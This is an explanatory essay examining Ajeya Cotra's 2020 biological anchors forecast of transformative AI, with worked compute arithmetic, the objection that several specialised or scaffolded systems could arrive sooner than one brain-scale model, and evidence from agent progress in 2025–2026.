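# Does transformative AI need one brain-scale training run? An objection to the biological anchors forecast

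## What the 2020 report defined and what it measured

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated when it might arrive. Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and her draft report became one of the most influential forecasts in the field. It is nicknamed "Bio Anchors" because Cotra anchors her estimate of how much computation AI will need to facts about brains, genomes and evolution.

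As a simplification, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train one model, of roughly human-brain scale, that would transform the economy by itself once people had copied it and put it to work everywhere. The objection is that several narrower models, or a weaker model with good software around it, might have the same effect sooner and for less money.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2021), Cotra explained that Open Philanthropy most wanted to know whether TAI within 10 to 20 years was a serious possibility, with a probability in the tens of percent. If it was, more money should go to AI risk, and the grants could be more specific because donors could already guess which institutions and which kinds of AI would matter.

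Earlier forecasters also compared computers with brains. Cotra mentioned Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, who estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in chip prices, and expected human-level AI once a computer that powerful became cheap, somewhere between 2010 and 2030. She thought this approach left out a large cost, because a computer that could run a mind is no use until someone finds the program to run on it. In modern machine learning, training is how that program is found, and her report tries to estimate what it would cost.

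### Parameters, FLOP and horizons

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released while Cotra was finishing her report, has 175 billion of them. In a training run, an algorithm sets the parameters by repeatedly feeding the model data, scoring its output and adjusting them slightly to improve the score. After the run, the model's owner can copy it as often as the hardware allows.

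Researchers measure a training run's computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures speed. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the report in the Alignment Newsletter, Cotra estimated that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra thought this was the most expensive training run in any published paper at the time.

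A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report, repeats Cotra's example of a language model. People read three or four words a second, so the model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words.

Effective horizon length is how long a model must act or read, in subjective time, to yield one useful data point for training. In the examples Cotra gave Filan, a language model predicts a word and can be scored at once, while a StarCraft model plays for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student may work on a hard maths problem for an hour before checking the answer, and an animal lives for years before it reproduces or fails to. The model has to run for the whole horizon to produce each data point, so a longer horizon multiplies the cost of training.

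A long horizon is a different problem from a noisy signal. If a trainer marks only one image label in ten, she can compensate by processing more images in parallel. But if the task is to walk to the kitchen, brew a pot of coffee and pour it, she can't mark anything until the sequence ends, unless she invents rewards for the intermediate steps.

### TAI, a transformative model, and a date

Cotra defines TAI by its effect, regardless of how many programs produce it or what they are like inside. She described it to Filan as "a software program or set of software programs" with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution, which she quantified as economic growth about ten times faster. The world economy doubles roughly every 25 years, and with TAI it would double every two and a half. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy chose this wording on purpose, so that it could discuss the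 consequences of AI without first settling whether AI would be one unified program or something more spread out, or whether it could have feelings. Holden Karnofsky's lay summary of the report, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, uses a looser definition, but he too writes of AI "systems" in the plural.

The term "transformative model" is much narrower. It means a single trained model that would have that effect by itself if it were copied and deployed widely. Cotra had in mind a product similar in kind to GPT-3, but capable and general enough to set off the transition alone. To qualify, the model would have to make the economy double within a few years if it were released into the world of 2020.

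The report calculates the year in which some AI project could afford the computation to train a transformative model. Cotra uses this year as a proxy for the arrival of TAI.

These are easy to confuse, but one can occur without another. Suppose that in 2040 a dozen specialised systems from different companies together raise growth from 3 percent a year to 30 percent. TAI has then arrived, although nobody has trained a transformative model and perhaps nobody could afford to. Or suppose that in 2045 a company has the money for the big training run but lacks suitable data. The date has then arrived without TAI.

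Filan told Cotra that a definition based only on impact is hard to reason about because it leaves open what the program looks like or does, and she agreed that this was a drawback. Nobody can add up the compute needed to train an unspecified set of programs, but one can at least try to estimate it for a single model of a given size. Despite its gaps, the proxy was therefore useful as "something concrete that we can get a median for", as Cotra put it to Filan. She was explicit that she was not predicting that TAI would take this form, and she named a collection of specialised models as one way it could come sooner. She said that Open Philanthropy, in its own planning, often pictured either one model or a cluster of similar models that together automate enough work.

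Cotra's definition of TAI already allows for many modest systems transforming the economy. The objection is therefore to the proxy, and the dispute is over whether the date for one big model is a good estimate of the date for TAI. Epoch AI calls the big-model date a "soft upper bound", arguing that training a single giant model is an unusually brute-force way to reach TAI.

Cotra did not expect the proxy to be her largest source of error. Her distribution for the computation needed to train a transformative model spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and she told Filan that the uncertainty from considerations outside the calculation was considerable but probably smaller. This is only partly reassuring, because if combined systems generally need less computation to train than a single transformative model, the proxy biases the median date later, and a wide distribution does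 not correct that bias.

### The virtual worker

To estimate the cost of training a transformative model, Cotra had to decide roughly how capable it would need to be. She pictured a virtual human, a program that could do whatever a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She believed that an economy that could copy such workers at will would grow fast enough to meet the definition of transformative AI.

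She did not think developers would build exactly that. A real transformative model might be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and she thought it could be somewhat less capable than a person overall. She told Filan that the virtual worker was "sufficient if not quite necessary". She added that it did not seem to be far more than necessary, because a model well below human level in many respects would not be transformative if someone trained it today.

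The first half of this is hard to dispute. The forecast depends on the second half more than its casual phrasing suggests, because that half is the justification for using the human brain as a guide to the size of the model. It is also a judgement about models working alone. A gap that disqualifies a lone model may matter much less if another program or a person can fill it.

### From the brain to a date

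The calculation starts with an estimate of the brain's computation, which Cotra based on a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. His central estimate is about 10^15 FLOP/s. The argument is that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons), each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. There are about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so computation inside neurons probably does not dominate the total. Sceptics reply that the brain may do a good deal more computation than this, and Cotra allowed for an error of a couple of orders of magnitude.

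Cotra next estimated the size of the model. A transformative model would not need every ability of a brain, so it could be smaller than one. But engineers' products tend to be less efficient than evolution's. Cotra's example was the camera, which is still bulkier than an equally sharp eye and takes more resources to make. Weighing both considerations, she settled on a model about ten times larger than the brain, running at about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She used the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to infer that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3.

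Cotra then converts model size into training computation. Larger models need more data points, a relationship that researchers had recently measured for language models, and each data point takes more computation when its horizon is longer. For a network of this size, Cotra's central estimates run from about 10^31 FLOP with short horizons to about 10^38 with long ones.

Cotra's report gives weight to six "anchors", each a hypothesis about which biological quantity best indicates how much computation training will need. Three of them use the brain-sized network just described and differ only in horizon: short (seconds to minutes), medium (up to about a week and a half) and long (up to decades), with weights of 20, 30 and 15 percent. The genome anchor, at 10 percent, gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime anchor, at 5 percent, starts from the computation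 a brain does while growing to adulthood, and the evolution anchor, at 10 percent, starts from the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. The three brain-sized anchors and the genome anchor, which together carry 75 percent of the weight, assume a single model running at about the brain's scale.

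All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. The last step is to estimate when such a run becomes affordable. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest single run would reach about $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years up to a ceiling of 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. The chance that a transformative model is affordable in a given year is the chance that the computation it requires, after algorithmic progress, falls below what that year's spending can buy.

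Rough arithmetic shows how much these trends lower the cost of training. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, a run of 10^31 FLOP would have cost $100 trillion, more than anyone could pay. If algorithmic efficiency doubles and the price of compute halves every two and a half years, and neither trend reaches a limit before then, the same result costs about $1.5 billion in 2040. At the long-horizon end, the cost is ten million times higher.

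### The dates in 2020

Cotra's calculation gave a 50 percent chance that by 2052 some actor would be willing and able to pay to train a transformative model, though she quoted Filan a median of 2053. Epoch AI lists the calculation's probabilities for other dates as 10 percent by 2031, about 47 percent before 2050 and about 78 percent by the end of the century.

Cotra's own figures for TAI itself were slightly different. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled them as a roughly 15 percent chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She described these as her bottom line from the exercise and close to what she believed all things considered. When she checked the spreadsheet during the interview with Filan, it showed about 20 percent for 2036.

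The small differences come from the step between the proxy and TAI itself. Cheaper routes to TAI, including combinations of systems, would bring it sooner, while missing data, unforeseen engineering problems and stalled research would delay it. The Alignment Newsletter reports that Cotra guessed these would roughly cancel at the median, so she rounded 2052 to 2050. In the nearer future, she expected the obstacles to matter more because researchers would have had less time to find a cheaper route, so she treated the calculated probabilities there as somewhat too high. Her median therefore included the possibility of TAI without a single transformative model only as part of an informal guess, and she did not estimate it separately. Her sensitivity analysis put the earliest plausible median at 2040 and the latest at 2080.

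## How requiring one model raises the compute estimate

Cotra's assumption that one model transforms the economy by itself raises her compute estimate mainly by lengthening the training horizon. In Part 3 of her report, she argues that such a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that training this ability could require horizons of months or years.

### From one model to long horizons

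Cotra saw two broad ways for a single model trained in 2020 to double the world economy by about 2024. It could take over so many kinds of jobs that large parts of the economy soon ran at the speed of AI workers. Or it could act as an automated scientist and speed up research on another powerful technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, by much more than tenfold. That technology would arrive within a couple of years and would in turn raise economic growth.

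Both roles involve work that the training data does not fully cover. A model that can replace any worker has to learn a new job about as fast as a person would. An automated scientist has to master a complex field with very little human help, because human researchers could not keep up with it.

Models acquire skills slowly through ordinary training. Professional StarCraft players practise for a few years, while AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years. OpenAI's system for the game Dota played for 7,000 years. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years, yet Cotra judged it much less useful than a person in virtually every job that depends on language. She suggested that this is because the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, applies the same simple rule to every data point, whereas people can reason about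 what a particular experience should teach them. Researchers had used the algorithm for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that anyone would design a human-level learner by hand.

She expected developers to use meta-learning instead, which means training a model to develop its own efficient way of learning new skills. Training by gradient descent would still be slow, but the finished model would learn quickly.

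Cotra used evolution to argue that meta-learning may require long horizons. She thinks natural selection improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, most of them lasting months or years. If it took about a generation to show which of two similar animals learned better, trainers might need as much subjective time to compare two similar models. She pictured copies of an agent competing and cooperating in simulated worlds for several subjective years per episode. Alternatively, a model might spend a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel before anyone judged the result.

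Cotra called this a "naive" default, and it is the weakest step in the argument. Evolution got its feedback through reproduction, which takes months or years no matter what the animal is learning. A trainer can test a model as soon as it has had time to learn a skill, so the horizon depends on which skills matter. It might be an hour for a game and months for a profession. By 2022 Cotra thought meta-learning might be unnecessary.

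Rohin Shah thought that even research had a shorter horizon than this argument suggests. In a comment on Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines*, he supposed that a scientist needs a year of 40-hour weeks to produce one data point. That is 2,000 hours, or about 7 million seconds, which is near the bottom of Cotra's long range. He considered this a very conservative overestimate. He also said that if meta-learning required too much compute, developers could train directly on some transformative task with a shorter horizon.

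### What a longer horizon costs

Cotra calculates the cost of training with a single formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

The formula multiplies the computation the model does per subjective second (F) by the effective horizon length in subjective seconds per data point (H) and by the number of data points (K × P^α). P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with model size.

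Her central value for F is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which she derived from the brain. To get P, she noted that typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she assumed that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, to match the speed of human speech, reading and reactions. These ranges give between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate towards the lower end, at 3 × 10^14, because researchers would try to use fewer parameters so that they need less data.

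She chose 0.8 for α, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. According to Shah's summary under *Draft report on AI timelines*, theory suggests a value of 1, while measurements on language models had given 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the method.

Cotra had no comparable measurements for H and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She divided the possibilities into three cases, which differ only in H:

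| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Median training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | about 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | about 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | about 1 year | about 10^38 |

The figures in the last column are medians of probability distributions that combine the uncertainty in all the inputs, and multiplying the inputs' central values together does not reproduce them. Shah multiplied the central values and got 10^29 FLOP for each second of horizon, whereas Cotra's distributions centre on about 10^30. He suspected that combining the uncertainties explained the difference.

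Later research gives the formula partial support. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes experiments in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. The compute required still followed a power law in model size, with a similar exponent, but the multiplier varied a lot between environments. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, which came out of work at Epoch, is more sceptical about using H in forecasts. It finds weak theoretical support and inconclusive measurements, and argues that using a task's full horizon overestimates the compute required because developers can do most of the training on shorter tasks. Someone learning to run a company, for instance, probably gets much of the useful feedback well before the annual results.

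### The video-game example

In 2020 nobody had clearly demonstrated a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra used her formula to argue that this might be because meta-learning would have required too much compute to try, rather than because it doesn't work.

People need hours to learn a new game well, so she set the horizon at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and gave it 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the calculation runs as follows:

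- Data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^10.
- Computation per data point: 3,600 × 10^11, or 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP.
- Total: about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the run would cost roughly $200 million, a lot of money for a model that plays games. (The formula printed in the report has 10^11 in place of the number of parameters. That would give about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the stated result requires 3 × 10^9.)

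The same model would cost about $65,000 to train with a horizon of one second. The example also shows that meta-learning does not always need a horizon of months. Cotra's multi-year figure applies only if the model must learn the kinds of things that take people years to learn, or needs some other ability that evolution took whole generations to select for.

### Concessions in the report

Cotra thought that networks trained on short horizons, with techniques much like those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 percent of the economically valuable work people do. In her most detailed example, customer service, a developer trains a language model on internet text, fine-tunes it on call transcripts, and then improves it using ratings from customers or supervisors. The horizon is at most the few minutes a call lasts, and probably much shorter, since a good reply usually depends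 on what the customer has just asked. She expected the same approach to work for routine coding, scheduling, looking up papers and repetitive factory work.

She also suggested building long tasks out of short ones. Deciding whether to sell a company may take its owner months, but the explicit reasoning consists of small steps, such as judging whether an offer is good or whether the business can attract more customers. Developers could train a model on steps like these, have it chain many of them together, and then train it to imitate the final decision directly. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned in essentially this way, by searching through many possible moves and training on the results. The software that chains the steps together is a form of scaffolding, meaning software around a trained model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with.

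People could fill the remaining gaps in a model's abilities. For example, a venture capitalist assesses one company after another and also maintains relationships that last for years. A model that was superhuman at the assessments would be valuable even if a person still handled the relationships. Cotra allowed that a model whose weaknesses people covered might still have a transformative impact. This is very close to the objection, because a person and a model that make up for each other's weaknesses are a combined system.

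How much compute these methods save is less clear when a task requires some long-horizon training anyway. Cotra illustrated this with horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the last. Training at each horizon uses a fixed share of the data left over from the shorter ones. If the share is 80 percent, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20 percent, the average is 4.4 years, because even a small amount of very long training accounts for most of the compute. She said differing intuitions about this were an important source of disagreement over timelines among the people she had talked to.

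In a later comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Shah estimated that training a model first on a short task and then on one with a horizon ten million times longer would reduce the compute needed by a little over a factor of ten. He called the calculation "super bogus", but on its figures, training for the long task would still take hundreds of thousands of times as much compute as training for the short one.

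Cotra accounted for these shortcuts in her weights. She gave the long horizon only 15 percent and considered the medium one the most likely, so the objection cannot explain the whole gap between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. But she kept the weights fixed over time, even though she thought the shortcuts were more likely to work in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She acknowledged that a more accurate model would shift probability towards short horizons in later years, which would make the median date earlier.

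### If one model does not have to do everything

If several systems can share the work, no single system has to replace an arbitrary employee or run a whole field of research. A customer-service model, for example, doesn't need to learn accounting. When the work changes, its owner can retrain it, give the new task to another program or leave it to a person. This defeats the argument that every model needs human-like learning, which removes much of the reason to expect long horizons.

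The systems together might not need to do everything either. Open Philanthropy later estimated how much more computation it would take to go from AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can perform virtually all of them. It chose 20 percent as the starting point rather than 50 because AI that can perform 50 percent might already be having a roughly transformative impact.

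The median compute estimate for the short horizon is about 3,000 times lower than for the medium horizon. On Cotra's trends for algorithms, chip prices and spending, a developer could afford the short-horizon training run about nine years earlier, or about fourteen years earlier if spending had stopped growing. Both figures assume a brain-sized model, and smaller models would also need less data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes a later analysis of data from 2020 to 2025, which found that Cotra had underestimated how fast the computation available to developers would grow. The actual gap in years is therefore probably shorter.

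Even without the one-model requirement, short-horizon training may not be enough. If people do all the learning that the models can't, progress depends on how fast people learn. That may be acceptable in a call centre, but Cotra's automated scientist has to speed up research by much more than tenfold, and some part of a combined system would have to absorb new ideas at that pace. At least one component might therefore need long-horizon training, even if the rest do not.

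### Testing the model in the world of 2020

Cotra judges whether a model is transformative by what it would do in an economy that no earlier AI has changed. This gives her a fixed level of capability, which she needs because she estimates the computation required to reach it with 2020 algorithms.

A real transformative model would arrive in a different world from that of 2020. Cotra expected a gradual run-up, and told Filan that a 50 percent chance of TAI by 2050 implied impressive advances in several fields in 2030 and 2040. Suppose that earlier systems have already raised growth from 3 percent to 15 percent, and that companies have reorganised around them. A new model that raises growth to 30 percent would complete the transition, even though it might have achieved far less by itself in 2020. In that case, the 2020 test would require a more capable model than the real transition does.

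Earlier systems could also make the last step harder. They would probably do the easier tasks first, so the model needed for the last step might have to be very good at the tasks with the longest horizons. The earlier systems could still do everything else.

Elsewhere in her argument, Cotra relied on gradual progress to rule out very early dates. She doubted the lifetime anchor partly because it implied that growth would jump from 3 percent to 30 percent with nothing in between. She also told Filan that her dates would have been at least about five years earlier if she had expected sudden change and put less trust in markets to spot a cheap opportunity. However, her 2020 test does not account for how much work earlier systems would leave for a later model to do.

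## Could several systems do it sooner?

The objection to Cotra's forecast is a short argument:

1. Cotra defines TAI by its effect on the economy, whatever produces that effect.
2. Combined systems, meaning several models together with ordinary programs and scaffolding, could have that effect.
3. Those systems would take less computation to train than one transformative model.
4. The year when one transformative model becomes affordable is therefore too late a date for TAI.

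The first premise is just the definition. Either of the next two could be false, and even if both are true, the conclusion follows only if a lack of computation is what holds TAI back.

### Where the objection comes from

Cotra raised it herself when she told Filan that specialised models, together with some hand-written code, might get there first.

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that transformative AI would almost certainly not arrive the way the calculation assumes. He expected narrow systems to be useful first, as they already were in translation and search. Their success would attract money, and their use in business would produce data on how people work with AI, which developers could use to train broader systems. Progress would come from better designs as well as bigger training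 runs. Eventually some combination of AIs would automate enough of science and engineering to be transformative, and there would never be a single "master run" that taught one AI the hardest tasks.

*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this possibility to the Industrial Revolution, which came from many interacting technologies. According to Alexander, Cotra thought this kind of transition might be more likely than one driven by a single training run. The comparison makes the second premise plausible, but during the Industrial Revolution people did all the work that the early machines couldn't, and growth took generations to speed up, whereas TAI requires growth to become ten times faster.

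The general idea is older than Cotra's report. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a collection of services. Specialised services combine to provide complex ones, and some only coordinate the others. Drexler was mainly concerned with safety, and wanted to show that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he restated the idea for large language models, describing general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of services.

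Cotra expected long training horizons because, she argued, a model able to replace any worker would have to learn new jobs as fast as a person does. Drexler separates the system that learns from the system that does the work, so the ability to learn still has to exist somewhere, but not inside each product. A translation program does not need the machinery for developing AI, because its developers can improve it centrally and send out a new version. Developers can also pool experience from every copy of a system, as when a fleet of self-driving cars provides millions of miles of driving data a day.

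### Two ways to use less computation

The objection has two versions, which save computation differently.

In one version, developers train many narrower models, such as one that handles customer calls, one that designs chips and one that reads medical scans. Each is smaller than a transformative model because it has less to learn. This resembles the early stages of Karnofsky's story.

In the other, developers train one model that is too weak to transform the economy alone and surround it with scaffolding. An old example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. It was mostly conventional software that searched through enormous numbers of moves. Cotra mentions that it also had some learned parameters, which determined how much value it gave to features such as a safe king. The system set these parameters by analysing thousands of master games. The learned part would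 have played poorly without the search.

Cotra's remark to Filan about specialised models and hand-written code includes some of both versions, but they need to be assessed separately because evidence for one can count against the other.

### Splitting one model into ten

Cotra did not calculate how much computation it would take to train a set of smaller models, but her formula for training computation gives a rough answer. In a typical neural network, the computation per data point grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In her formula, the number of data points grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. If the horizon stays the same, total computation therefore grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.8.

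A model 1/n the size of the large one then takes n^-1.8 times as much compute to train, so n such models take n × n^-1.8, or n^-0.8, times as much. For ten models, that is about 16 percent of the compute for the large run. If the exponent were 0.37, the lowest value in Shah's summary, instead of 0.8, the ten models would take 43 percent.

If algorithms, chip prices and spending follow Cotra's trends, a total bill of 16 percent of the original cost becomes affordable about two years earlier. If ten companies each train one of the models, each pays 1.6 percent of the original cost, and the date moves up by four to five years in total. This difference is real but modest for a forecast with a median around 2050, and shortening the horizon from hours to seconds saves far more.

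The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that ten models can divide up the large model's abilities without overlap. In her customer-service example, Cotra guessed that learning to write sensible English would be a significant fraction of the work of training the whole model. A tutoring model and a legal model would need the same English. Drexler's own example counts more strongly against the objection. He points out that even a system with the narrow task of translation might benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry, psychology and engineering, since people translate texts about all of these.

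Suppose that some share of the large model's parameters encodes skills that all ten models need, and that the models divide the rest equally. The same formula then gives:

| Share that every model needs | Size of each model | Total cost of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% of the large model | 16% of the large run |
| 10% | 19% | 50% |
| 20% | 28% | 101% |
| 50% | 55% | 341% |

The saving disappears once about a fifth of the parameters are common to all the models, because developers have to teach the same things ten times.

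Developers can avoid this by training the common part once and then adapting it to each job. But the common part may be large. If it is half the size of the original model, it costs 29 percent as much to train, and if it is 80 percent of the size, it costs 67 percent, not counting the specialised training. That is still cheaper than Cotra's run, but it is also one big run for one general model. A developer who has paid for that run has good reason to sell the model for as many jobs as possible.

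A single model can also be partly specialised. Cotra cites Google's GShard, a "mixture of experts" that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each input. Such a model does less computation per parameter than the proportional rule implies, so a developer may get part of the saving without training separate products.

### Making up for a weaker model

Under the same formula, a model one-tenth the size needs 1.6 percent as much compute to train and one-tenth as much to run. It can therefore run for ten times as many steps as the large model on the same amount of compute. Scaffolding might be the better approach if those extra steps make up for what the smaller model lacks.

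Several systems clearly would do some tasks sooner. If a model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, and its attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89 percent of the time. But the user needs a way to tell which attempt worked. A programmer can run tests and a mathematician can use a proof checker, but a company choosing a ten-year strategy has no similar way to check. If the model lacks some necessary concept, its attempts won't be independent, and it may fail all ten times for the same reason.

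Long tasks are another difficulty. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time, so scaffolding has to catch errors and the model has to be good enough to recognise them.

Cotra cites OpenAI's system for the video game Dota as an encouraging example. A typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system learned to play at a high level with a training horizon of about two minutes. Its mastery of fast combat made up for its mediocre long-range strategy. A system can evidently win despite being weak at the long-horizon part of a task, at least when it is superhuman at the short-horizon part.

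In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander similarly argues that few human projects take years and that people can usually divide those that do. Employees may not stay at an AI company for even a year, so a succession of people who each plan only months ahead can apparently do valuable research. By analogy, scaffolding could pass a long project from one short stretch of AI work to the next. The analogy omits that new employees absorb a project's history and unwritten assumptions within weeks, the kind of fast learning that Cotra thought would take a lot of compute to train. Good notes and a large working memory might replace much of that learning.

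### Is the one-model date a latest date?

A transformative model is enough for TAI, so TAI should arrive no later than the first such model, and other routes can only bring it forward. But Cotra's date is not an upper bound on TAI's arrival, because she estimates when the money for the computation will be available, and a developer needs more than that to build the model.

TAI arrives as soon as one route to it has all its necessary ingredients. Suppose the computation for one transformative model becomes affordable in 2052, Cotra's date, but nobody has suitable training data until 2060. Suppose also that the computation for a set of combined systems becomes affordable in 2045, but the data and engineering aren't ready until 2055. TAI then arrives in 2055 through the combined systems, three years later than Cotra's date, even though they needed less computation.

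Cotra allowed for missing data, but Karnofsky points out that developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way for an AI to practise the key task an enormous number of times. He thought this last step might be prohibitively difficult. Letting a program run millions of clinical trials, for example, is much harder than letting it play millions of games of StarCraft.

This reply answers anyone who treats the date as a guaranteed latest date. It is a weaker answer to the claim that combined systems would be faster, because those systems may also need less of the scarce data. A customer-service model can learn from recorded calls. Products already in use generate more data, as Karnofsky expected and as Drexler's self-driving cars illustrate. Cotra also describes a way to need less human feedback. If judging work takes a much smaller model than doing it, developers can train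 a small judging model on relatively few human ratings and then use it repeatedly to train the larger model.

Karnofsky's main defence is that he uses the biological anchors calculation to judge which dates would be surprising, and that it was never meant to pinpoint a year. He contrasts it with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, whereas this calculation leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. By 2060 developers should be able to afford some of the largest training runs anyone has imagined needing, and they will have had 40 years to work on everything else. Karnofsky therefore gave TAI about a 50 percent chance by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100. For 2036 he said at least 10 percent, and he had little sympathy for estimates above 50 percent.

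Karnofsky expected a combination of systems and still put his 50 percent date several years after Cotra's. This was partly because he lowered his probabilities, since he thought so dramatic a claim carried a burden of proof. His forecast still shows that someone can expect TAI to arrive the way the objection describes without expecting it sooner.

The bounding defence doesn't fully justify how Cotra used her result. According to Astral Codex Ten, she treated the single-run date as an upper bound for some reasons and a lower bound for others, then compromised by making it her central estimate. That works only if the two sets of reasons roughly cancel, as she guessed they do, and the objection is an argument for giving one set more weight.

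### The work left to people

The second premise, that combined systems could transform the economy, has a problem separate from the cost of training. A set of narrow systems leaves gaps that may limit growth.

As an extreme case, suppose AI does half of all work instantly and for free, while people do the other half at their old pace. If every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, everyone can move to the human half, and output doubles and then stops rising. Growth of 30 percent a year would reach that limit in less than three years. Automating 90 percent of work would allow a tenfold increase, or about nine years of such growth. Real economies are more flexible, because buyers can switch towards whatever AI makes cheap, but automating the last tenth of the work can still matter more than automating the first half.

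History gives some support to this worry. Cotra notes that technology has already automated most of the work people did in 1500, which was mainly farming. People moved into other jobs, and the world economy now grows at about 3 percent a year. Narrow AI systems could likewise take over much of today's work and earn a great deal of money without producing TAI.

A transformative model would have an advantage because its owners could move copies of it to whatever computer work remained. Combined systems would need to match this, either by including a general model or by producing new specialist systems very quickly. Both approaches would still leave physical work to people until robots improved.

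### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The market has so far favoured general models over many separately trained specialists. Developers sell the same model for programming, research, customer service and office work, and increasingly run it as an agent that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. They also run agents in teams, where some divide up the work and others do it or check it. These teams somewhat resemble Drexler's services, but their members are often copies of one model, so one training run is enough for all of them. This is evidence against the version of the objection that relies on many narrow models and for the version that relies on scaffolding.

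The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which AI agents begin to fail. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, agents in early 2026 were completing tasks that take a person several hours and were close to completing day-long ones. By the end of the year, they often finished software tasks that take a person a day or more. METR tests the model and its scaffolding together, so the trend does not show how much each contributes.

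Alexander identifies a bend in this trend around 2024, when developers began having models use much more computation at run time to work through a problem before answering. Cotra's formula has no term for this because it counts only training computation. Alexander doubts this matters much to her forecast, which has to cover about twelve orders of magnitude.

Rough arithmetic still suggests a large gap between Cotra's estimates and what agents can do. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts GPT-3's training at about 10^23 FLOP. It also reports an analysis by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data, in which each year the computation available for a training run grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3 times more efficient. Together these multiply effective computation by 10.7 a year, which gives about 10^29 FLOP after six years, measured in 2020 algorithms. Agents were doing a day's programming even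 though Cotra's median for a brain-sized model was a hundred times higher than this with a short horizon, and more than a hundred thousand times higher with a horizon of 8.8 hours.

This is good evidence for the third premise, at least for software. A long task does not require an equally long training horizon, and a model well short of Cotra's sizes can be very capable with the right tools. But software is a favourable case because a system can often test its own work, and nobody has shown that the same amount of computation is enough for the rest of the economy.

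Cotra's forecast now looks late, but the one-model assumption isn't necessarily the reason. Alexander doesn't list it among the causes and instead blames algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30 percent a year but which ran at about 200 percent. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, its median for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Faster progress also shrinks the benefit of splitting up a model. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the saving from ten perfectly separate models is worth about nine months.

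The effects on the economy have been slower to appear. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, six large AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, and the resulting demand was already raising the prices of components and consumer electronics. These effects come from spending on AI, though, while TAI depends on the work that AI does.

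Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported a Stanford researcher's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as businesses entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. On this theory, a new technology does little for measured productivity while companies reorganise around it, but raises it afterwards. If that is right, current productivity figures understate the eventual effect of existing systems. Even so, a doubling of productivity growth is far smaller than a tenfold increase in economic growth.

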